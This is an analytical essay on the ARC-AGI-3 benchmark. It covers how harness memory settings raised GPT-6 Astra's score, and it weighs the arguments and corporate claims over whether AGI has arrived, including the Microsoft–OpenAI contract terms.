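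The number of actions to beat was originally the second-best player's. In April, ARC Prize replaced this with the median player's, so that one person's lucky choice would matter less, and allowed some extra credit for beating people. The median includes only people who completed the level, so it is a stricter standard than the average participant, just as excluding candidates who failed made the comparison stricter for GPT-4's bar exam result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

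A forum user, momom2, objects that this scoring guarantees people a high score, punishes anything slightly worse than them and hides anything much better. It does guarantee people a high score, since 100% is defined as the human level. But some untrained people can solve the games on first sight, and in March the best AI systems failed at them almost completely.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

ARC Prize doesn't publish the 55 "semi-private" games used to test companies' models, and it reserves another 55 for its competition. The Sol scores on the public games come from OpenAI.

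| Date (2026) | Model | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official | 0.5% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Official | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
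| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The April revision of the paper lists Opus 4.6 as the leader at launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had originally reported Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the leader, with 0.37%. Both scored below 1%.

Scores in ARC Prize's competition are much lower than Astra's. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reported a score of 16.53 on hidden games in November. Competitors' systems can run for at most nine hours and have no internet connection, so they cannot use a large commercial model.

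### What the harness remembered

A person remembers a plan from one move to the next. A language model receives a new request for each move, so the harness (the software that sends the requests) has to include anything the model needs from earlier moves, such as its plan.

In July OpenAI complained that ARC Prize's harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept a record of the model's past moves and brief notes, but deleted the oldest part once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One retained the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

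The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%. That comparison favours Sol because its score came from the public games, which are easier. In the same article, Chollet accepts general settings available to every customer, but rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of it.

ARC Prize tested Astra both ways in September. In the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning and used compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for different amounts of reasoning, including these:

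| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness at maximum effort. What the harness kept affected the score more than the reasoning effort setting did. The article also criticises the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% because the scores came from different harnesses. With the standard harness for both, Sol scores 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

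ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the standard harness. Its report on the previous year's competition, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), listed memory among the abilities the new games would require, so a harness that manages the model's memory handles part of what the games are meant to test. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with its own notes. A common harness also lets people compare models from different companies.

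But the human players kept their memories throughout and did not have to rely on written notes. The adapter also stores only the model's own observations and reasoning, with no advice about the games. The designers of some other harnesses have studied the games and supplied a strategy. One such harness, built at Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The adapter's score is therefore fairer for comparing models with people, though the standard score is fairer for comparing models with each other.

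### Why a full score is not proof of AGI

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, but says this was wrong for the leading models. Greg Kamradt, the organisation's president, said in a statement published by OpenAI that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

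ARC Prize still says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. The games are small, the same action always has the same effect, and each game has a fixed goal, whereas problems outside the test are often open-ended. In April, ARC Prize wrote that "AGI is here when a system can learn like a human", and presented its human results as proof that this had not happened. The two statements are compatible because failing at games that ordinary people can learn is good evidence that a system doesn't learn like a human, but success shows only that it can learn games of this kind.

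How much more it shows depends on whether the scores predict anything else. Chollet admitted in 2019 that nobody had established this for the original puzzles. He hoped that a program able to solve them could learn many other tasks from a few examples, but warned that he might be as wrong as the researchers who had expected chess programs to explain human thought. Aguilera Briones similarly worries that the benchmark might measure only the ability to solve one class of puzzle. Astra had a near-perfect score but succeeded at only about a fifth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

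Failure can also have more than one cause. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that the main difficulty in ARC-AGI-3 is perceiving the grids, which models receive as numbers, rather than planning. The paper *ARC-AGI-3* takes the Duke result as evidence against this, because Opus 4.6 could play a game in the same format once it had the right strategy. But the Duke harness also let the model write programs to analyse the grids, which could have helped it perceive them.

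### Does practice defeat the purpose?

Chollet's measure gives little credit for skill that comes from practising nearly identical tasks. But a developer can ask a model to invent puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the reasoning behind the answers that pass. Repeating this could produce millions of practice puzzles.

*ARC-AGI-3* says its developers believe that leading models had trained on material like this for versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. One piece of evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours. In its reasoning, it still translated 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code.

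ARC Prize made such preparation harder in version 3. It published only 25 of the 135 games and gave the private ones mostly different rules. It also regarded two games as too similar if one program could solve both with half as much code as two separate programs. A company could still invent thousands of games without instructions and train a model on them, and ARC Prize could not tell this from the score.

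A model that has practised on many games and can now learn a really new one quickly has still gained a useful ability, and the human players had probably played video games too. But such training would undermine the conclusion that the model needs as little experience as a person. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests a further check, in which testers vary a puzzle in controlled ways. A system that has understood the rule should keep its approach when they change only the puzzle's appearance, and change it when they change the rule.

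### Moving the bar or correcting it

There have been three versions in seven years, but the record mostly suggests that ARC Prize did not create version 3 to keep AGI out of reach. In 2019, before any system had done well on version 1, Chollet had already criticised his own puzzles for being too closed. He suggested letting the test-taker interact with a task and scoring the test-taker by how much feedback it needed. Version 3 counts actions in a game, which is close to that proposal. Version 2 was a smaller change, with harder puzzles in the same format.

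However, ARC Prize looks for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". A low score at launch is therefore partly a result of how the designers chose the tasks, and is weak evidence of how far AI is from human ability overall. How long a version stays hard for AI may be more informative. *ARC-AGI-3* describes version 1 as a durable benchmark from 2019 to 2024, but scores on version 3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months.

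For the next version, ARC Prize is considering how to test open-ended innovation and an AI's ability to improve itself. Most people could not do well at either without training. If ARC Prize drops the rule that ordinary people must be able to pass, a system's failure will no longer show that it falls short of ordinary people.

### What the efficiency score leaves out

Counting actions doesn't measure how much computing a system uses. A system can consider thousands of possible moves before making one, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the move it makes. Chollet mentioned that his formula could also include efficiency in computing, time and energy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of systems built for the benchmark, found that on earlier versions, some systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000.

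ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* therefore plots scores against cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The human participants received about $12.78 for each game they tried, before bonuses, so Astra cost about 27 times as much. The gap is far larger if Astra's price is compared with the cost of the energy a person's brain uses, which ARC Prize puts at less than a tenth of a cent per game, but that comparison is uneven because Astra's price has to cover hardware as well as electricity. Prices also change, so Astra could become cheaper than people without learning more efficiently.

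The count also begins with the first move, so it leaves out everything Astra and the human players learned beforehand. The results support the claim that Astra can learn these games in fewer moves than most people who complete them. They do not show that it is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because nobody has measured how much relevant knowledge Astra or the players already had.

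## Has AGI been reached, and who decides?

When Greg Brockman told reporters in September 2026 that the AGI era had begun, he cited Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games but did not say what he meant by AGI. Seven months earlier, four academics at the University of California San Diego had argued in a *Nature* comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that language models already had general intelligence (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They defined the term, gave evidence and answered objections, which makes their article a much better case to examine than the announcements that followed.

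### The argument that AGI is already here

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had already declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, as Musser recounts. Their reason was that language models could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. This was an argument about breadth, and the models of that year were weak at much of what they attempted. Chen and colleagues also claim depth, meaning strong performance within each field.

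They start from an informal definition of general intelligence, which Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes: "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". They accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but think clear cases are enough to work with, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't.

They then remove requirements they consider unfair. In the university's account of the article, Erika Johnson lists four: being perfect, mastering every field, thinking the way people do, and surpassing people. No individual meets the first two, so a machine shouldn't have to either. They also set aside speed, efficiency and profit, which they regard as possible results of general intelligence, not part of it.

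Their evidence comes in three tiers:

1. Basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test.
2. Gold-medal results in academic olympiads, "PhD-level" problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
3. Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

Chen and colleagues say that leading models have reached the first two. Almost no human reaches the third, so falling short of it does not show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

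The last step is an inference from behaviour. People judge whether someone understands something by what she says and does, and become more confident as the evidence accumulates. Philosophers call this inference to the best explanation. General intelligence would explain her performance better than luck or memorised answers would. Chen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models, and add that people credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad medal.

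The definition requires a system to do almost all the cognitive tasks that people can do, but the second tier consists of only a few difficult ones. An olympiad medal is good evidence that a person has the easier abilities too, but a model can solve olympiad problems and still fail to remember a conversation from the day before. "PhD-level" is also too vague to give the argument much support, because a model can answer graduate exam questions without being able to do good research.

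Chen and colleagues also answer a series of objections, including these.

| Objection | Their answer |
|---|---|
| Models have no inner picture of the world | They need only predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
| Models don't set their own goals | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, and would still count as intelligent |
| Models have no body | People would call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, and Stephen Hawking's disability did not reduce his intelligence |
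| Models confidently state falsehoods | People have false memories and biases too |
| Models need far more examples than a child | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as an equal who took one |

### Are people and machines equal black boxes?

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, objects to treating people and language models as black boxes that can be judged by their outputs alone. The concept of intelligence comes from people, and nobody fully understands how the human mind produces behaviour, so there is no competing explanation to rule out. But engineers built language models and know the principle behind them, which is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Vannacci thinks this is enough to explain what the models do, without any appeal to understanding. To establish AGI, researchers would therefore need behaviour that this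 mechanism could not fully explain.

That condition is too strict. A machine's mechanism always determines its behavior, so no machine could meet the condition, even though Vannacci accepts that AGI is possible in principle. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, the same rule would be a reason to stop calling people intelligent.

People can also know how engineers trained a model without knowing how it solves a problem. Natural selection explains why people have capable brains, but not how a mathematician finds a particular proof. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the article, told Erika Johnson that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

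Vannacci is right, though, on the narrower point that people know more about where a model's answers come from than about where a person's come from. That knowledge can make the same answer weaker evidence when a model gives it.

### How much does behaviour prove?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes this narrower point in the discussion at Daily Nous, along with an older one. He imagines an enormous look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would behave perfectly but have no intelligence, so intelligence can't just be a matter of producing the right behaviour.

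Such a table could never exist. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30<sup>1000</sup> possible texts of 1,000 characters, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>, and the observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin accepts this but says it is beside the point, because the example is about what the word "intelligence" means. He is right, and any definition that mentions only inputs and outputs has this problem.

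But the size of the table matters when we ask what a real system is doing. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models in Jones and Bergen's Turing test, has 405 billion parameters, far too few to store a reply to every conversation, so it has to work out most replies somehow. Maudlin responds that language models only prove that an unintelligent system can give generally good answers without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

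His stronger point is that anyone inferring intelligence from behaviour should use all the available evidence, including what produced the behaviour. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but a glance would no longer be enough if she knew that many people had spent years making convincing imitations.

A calculation with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that before an exam, an examiner thinks a candidate is equally likely to have or lack a broad understanding of the subject. A candidate with that understanding passes 90% of the time. Without it, a person passes 5% of the time, but a model passes 60% of the time because it has trained on many similar questions.

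- After a person passes, the chance that she has the understanding is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.05), or about 95%.
- After the model passes, the chance is 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

The examiner can then give the model a second test on unfamiliar material, which a model without the understanding would pass only 10% of the time. If the model passes this too, and the two results are independent, the chance that it has the understanding rises to about 93%. So asking for more evidence from a machine isn't the bias that Chen and colleagues suggest it is, though more evidence can be enough. But when another commenter asked Maudlin whether good enough results could ever persuade him by themselves, he said no.

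Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, accuses the article of begging the question. He separates the metaphysical question of what intelligence is from the question of how anyone could find out whether a machine has it. His objection is strongest against the word "intelligence" in the article's title, since someone who thinks intelligence is more than performance will not accept a definition based on performance. It is weaker against a claim about AGI, because the definitions from OpenAI and Google DeepMind concern what a system can do, and a system could meet them whatever intelligence turns out to be.

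The authors' choice of term therefore matters. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, criticizes them for moving from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that suggests superintelligence or science-fiction robots. The post describes human-level intelligence as a "grab bag" of related abilities, so that machines have it in one sense and lack it in another.

### Bodies, goals and mistakes

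The answer about bodies fits badly with the authors' definition. As Daniel Story points out at Daily Nous, they define general intelligence by comparison with what people can do, then say that asking about tasks that need a body is biased towards people. They could reply that movement isn't a cognitive task, but the definition does not settle whether tasks that take both thought and movement count, such as finding a mug in a stranger's kitchen.

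Hawking is also a poor example. Will Conner, another commenter, notes that Hawking had a body and pursued his own goals. Hawking had also spent about two decades learning about the world before he became ill. His case shows that someone can keep his intelligence after losing most movement, but it doesn't show that someone could acquire intelligence without ever having had a body.

Conner similarly objects that a comparison with the Oracle of Delphi does little to refute some experts' view that a general intelligence must form new goals in new situations and adapt as it pursues them. Results since February have weakened his objection slightly, because Astra had to work out the aim of each ARC-AGI-3 game for itself, though only after somebody had started the game. The Oracle would clearly fail OpenAI's charter definition, which requires "highly autonomous" systems.

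The answer about mistakes only partly succeeds. People do misremember, but one commenter suggests that a philosophy professor could say in advance which of her answers were likely to be wrong, and the mistakes would mostly be in those, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. A tester could check this by asking people and models how confident they are in each answer and comparing that with how often they are right.

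The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects to the comparison with the chess master. She thinks children and language models must learn in different ways because they need such different amounts of language. She may be right, but Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by the skill a system ends up with, not by how it learns. Chollet's definition depends mainly on how much experience the system needed, so a slow learner scores badly however good it becomes. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, agrees with Chollet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet.

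A reader of Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* raised a further problem. He said that people who make the comparison don't require machines to master every field, because no person can, but ignore that machines have far more memory, data and energy than any person. He likened this to firing a projectile from a cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that one has achieved flight. This is a good objection to a claim about efficiency, but it does not refute a claim about what the machine can do.

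Another reader asked what the "it" is that is supposedly intelligent, since the companies that sell the models draw the line between one model and the next, or between two conversations with the same model. Testers can solve most of this problem by specifying one version of a model and the software around it. But the article refers to "current LLMs" as a group, and no single system necessarily has all the group's achievements. GPT-4.5, for example, passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test, but other models won the olympiad medals.

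### "AGI has arrived"

The claims about Astra avoid that problem by naming a model, though Brockman soon became less specific. At the launch he said people looking back might decide AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model. When he later shared Huang's post, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). Testing Astra could not refute that later claim, because a different model might satisfy it.

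OpenAI itself was more cautious and made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, as Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out. Altman had recently called AGI a "very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

In a post on 6 September, Huang wrote that AGI had arrived, and cited four years of rapid progress in OpenAI's models. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, with 400,000 more Nvidia processors to follow, as The Free Press Journal reported. These figures show Huang's commercial interest in the claim, because he sells the hardware, but they are not evidence of what the model can do.

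Marcus replied the same day that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition, and called the post an effort at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". He estimated that Astra met one or two of the ten criteria he and Brundage had agreed on. But his first reaction, which gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI*, was that Astra looked "pretty impressive" and seemed to be a genuine advance.

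Marcus's list doesn't establish his further claim that Astra falls short "by conventional definitions". Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) notes that the list is a proposal, not an accepted standard. An ordinary person would probably meet no more of its criteria than Astra does. Marcus's criticism that Huang gave no definition is stronger.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a better challenge than Marcus's list, because nearly everyone can do the tasks Walsh has in mind. One such failure would refute a claim that Astra matches *all* human cognitive abilities, but Chen and colleagues require only "almost all", so for their claim the number and importance of the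 failures would matter.

Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, gave a different reason for not believing that Astra has achieved AGI. She said that no definition or measure is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra falls short either, so her reason supports concluding that the question has no definite answer yet.

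Goertzel told Musser that Astra lacked a creative spark and did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster. Most definitions of AGI require a machine to be able to do everything a person can, not to do more, so only his complaint about creativity is relevant to whether Astra qualifies.

Some observers agreed with Brockman and Huang by using a much lower standard. Forrester, the consultancy that published *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, had predicted four stages of AGI, the first of them between 2026 and 2030. A first-stage system works effectively "within a specific domain under close supervision", carries out related tasks over several days, and notices gaps in its knowledge but does not reliably fill them. Astra may well do this, but a system that works in one specific domain would be narrow under nearly every other definition of AGI. Forrester was also judging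 its own prediction.

### What Astra was tested on

The AGI Society compared Astra with the tests that researchers had proposed. Its report combines several kinds of evidence, which the table below separates.

| Source of the evidence | Test | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
| OpenAI | OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer) | 72.6% |
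| OpenAI | Agents' Last Exam (realistic office tasks) | 59.3% |
| OpenAI | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (software and system administration) | 57.9% |
| OpenAI | AutomationBench (workflows with many steps) | 41.4% |
| Earlier GPT models | Turing's imitation game | No result of its own |
| Earlier GPT models | Lovelace test of originality | No result of its own |

OpenAI's reported scores show that Astra is capable but still fails many office tasks. According to Business Standard, its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes per task, while Astra took 40. Astra's score was seven percentage points higher. This is a clear improvement, but a gain of that size does not look like a change from one kind of machine to another.

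For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the AGI Society relies on what earlier GPT models did, and Astra may not match those results. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's experiment depended heavily on its persona, so it doesn't show how Astra would do with a prompt of its own. Newer models also do worse at some tasks. Live Science reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found Astra weaker than Sol on benchmarks of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning about long documents.

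The society found that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. Its survey includes the coffee test, the robot student test and benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars, which Astra could take only if it had a suitable machine to control. Software alone could take other tests in the survey, such as one by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe that generates new interactive environments and adjusts to fast and slow systems, making it a practical counterpart to Legg and Hutter's measure.

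The evidence supports a claim that Astra is strong at several kinds of computer work and at learning unfamiliar games. Results are missing for some of the other abilities that researchers have proposed to test. Because a missing result is neither a pass nor a failure, the evidence cannot support a verdict on the full range.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about the word

Further tests would settle only some of the disagreement. The philosopher David Chalmers recommends checking whether a dispute is merely verbal by forbidding the disputed word and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. If Huang and Marcus could not say "AGI", they might agree about most of what Astra can do. Three of the most common objections to claims of AGI mix disagreement about the word with disagreement about what AI can do.

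One objection is that a language model does not keep learning from experience after its developer releases it. Nobody seriously disputes this, but how well saved notes can make up for it over months of work is still an open factual question. Whether a system that depends on notes should be called AGI depends on how the term is defined. Chen and colleagues accept systems with this weakness, while Hendrycks and colleagues' definition excludes them.

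The dispute about reliability is more factual. OpenAI's internal tests found that Astra made things up 4.2% of the time, compared with 12.2% for Sol. Artificial Analysis found rates of 51% for Astra and 92% for Sol, according to Live Science. The tests differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but they give very different impressions of the same model. After the launch, OpenAI changed its published figure to 2.0% and then changed it back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspect the company of rerunning tests under slightly different conditions until it got the best scores.

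The ARC-AGI-3 score changed too, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9% on OpenAI's website, according to a Fortune report cited by Live Science. Both figures match results that ARC Prize published for the same harness, the lower at maximum reasoning effort and the higher at high effort. OpenAI apparently replaced one result with a better one, which is selective but not false. Even if everyone agreed on the error rate, they would still have to decide how reliable an AGI must be.

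The dispute about physical tasks is almost entirely about what "AGI" means, because nobody claims that Astra can repair a car. Early ideas of AGI included such work, but most of the field adopted narrower definitions as robotics fell behind, according to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*. There may be good reasons to leave out physical work, but anyone who says that critics keep raising the standard should admit that this change lowered it.

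Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. The region's exact boundary matters only when the driver gets close. Goertzel and his colleagues were still far from AGI around 2002. The phrase "machines with broad abilities" was enough to distinguish their aim from building chess programs, and their conflicting definitions hardly affected what they did next.

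Systems like Astra meet some of those definitions and fail others, so the differences between them now matter. But an employer considering Astra needs to know its error rate on the work in question, and can usually ignore whether it counts as AGI. Similarly, a driver who has nearly reached the Bay Area needs to know whether to go to Oakland or San Jose, and arguing about where the region begins will not tell her.

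### When money depended on the answer

For several years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received a licence to its technology, but the licence did not cover AGI. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached that point. The exclusion was meant to prevent an investor from owning a technology that OpenAI expected to transform the world.

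This gave the decision to a board with a lot to gain from it, since declaring AGI could cut off Microsoft's access to new models. The board had only the charter's definition to apply. If it wanted to end the arrangement, it could have read "most economically valuable work" loosely, and Microsoft could have insisted on a strict reading.

In December 2024, The Information reported that Microsoft and OpenAI had privately agreed in 2023 to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the most its earliest investors were entitled to receive.

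Profit is much easier to check than intelligence, although the phrase "capable of generating" still left room for argument. But a very popular program that did only one job could reach the threshold, while a machine as versatile as any person might never reach it if competitors sold similar machines cheaply. The threshold made sense in a contract because it ensured that the investors were paid before they lost their rights, but it would be a poor definition of general intelligence for anybody else.

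The companies changed the arrangement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business. An independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. This took the final decision away from OpenAI, which stood to gain from it. However, in their announcement the companies did not name the experts or say which definition they would use. Without a definition, the experts could disagree for the same reasons as everyone else. Aguilera Briones asks about these points in the audit of authority.

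The new terms also made the panel's verdict less important. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including models developed after AGI, until 2032. The verdict still affected Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its access to confidential research methods. That access would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first.

By the time OpenAI released Astra, declaring AGI no longer had any effect under its contract with Microsoft, according to Brockman. He could therefore welcome reporters to the AGI era without asking a panel to confirm it or costing Microsoft any money. Under the 2019 terms, the same claim from OpenAI's board could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's next models.

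Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, xAI, asked a court to decide the question. In February 2024 he sued OpenAI in California, seeking a ruling that, among other things, GPT-4 was already AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. His complaint cited GPT-4's place in the 90th percentile on the bar exam, the figure that Martínez later disputed. It also cited a paper in which Microsoft's own researchers called GPT-4 an early but still incomplete version of AGI.

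Although Musk was a critic of OpenAI, he had to argue that its technology was extraordinarily capable, while the company itself had a reason to deny it.

Musk withdrew the suit in June 2024, a day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so the court never ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He sued again in federal court that August, but that case came to focus on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose as a charity.
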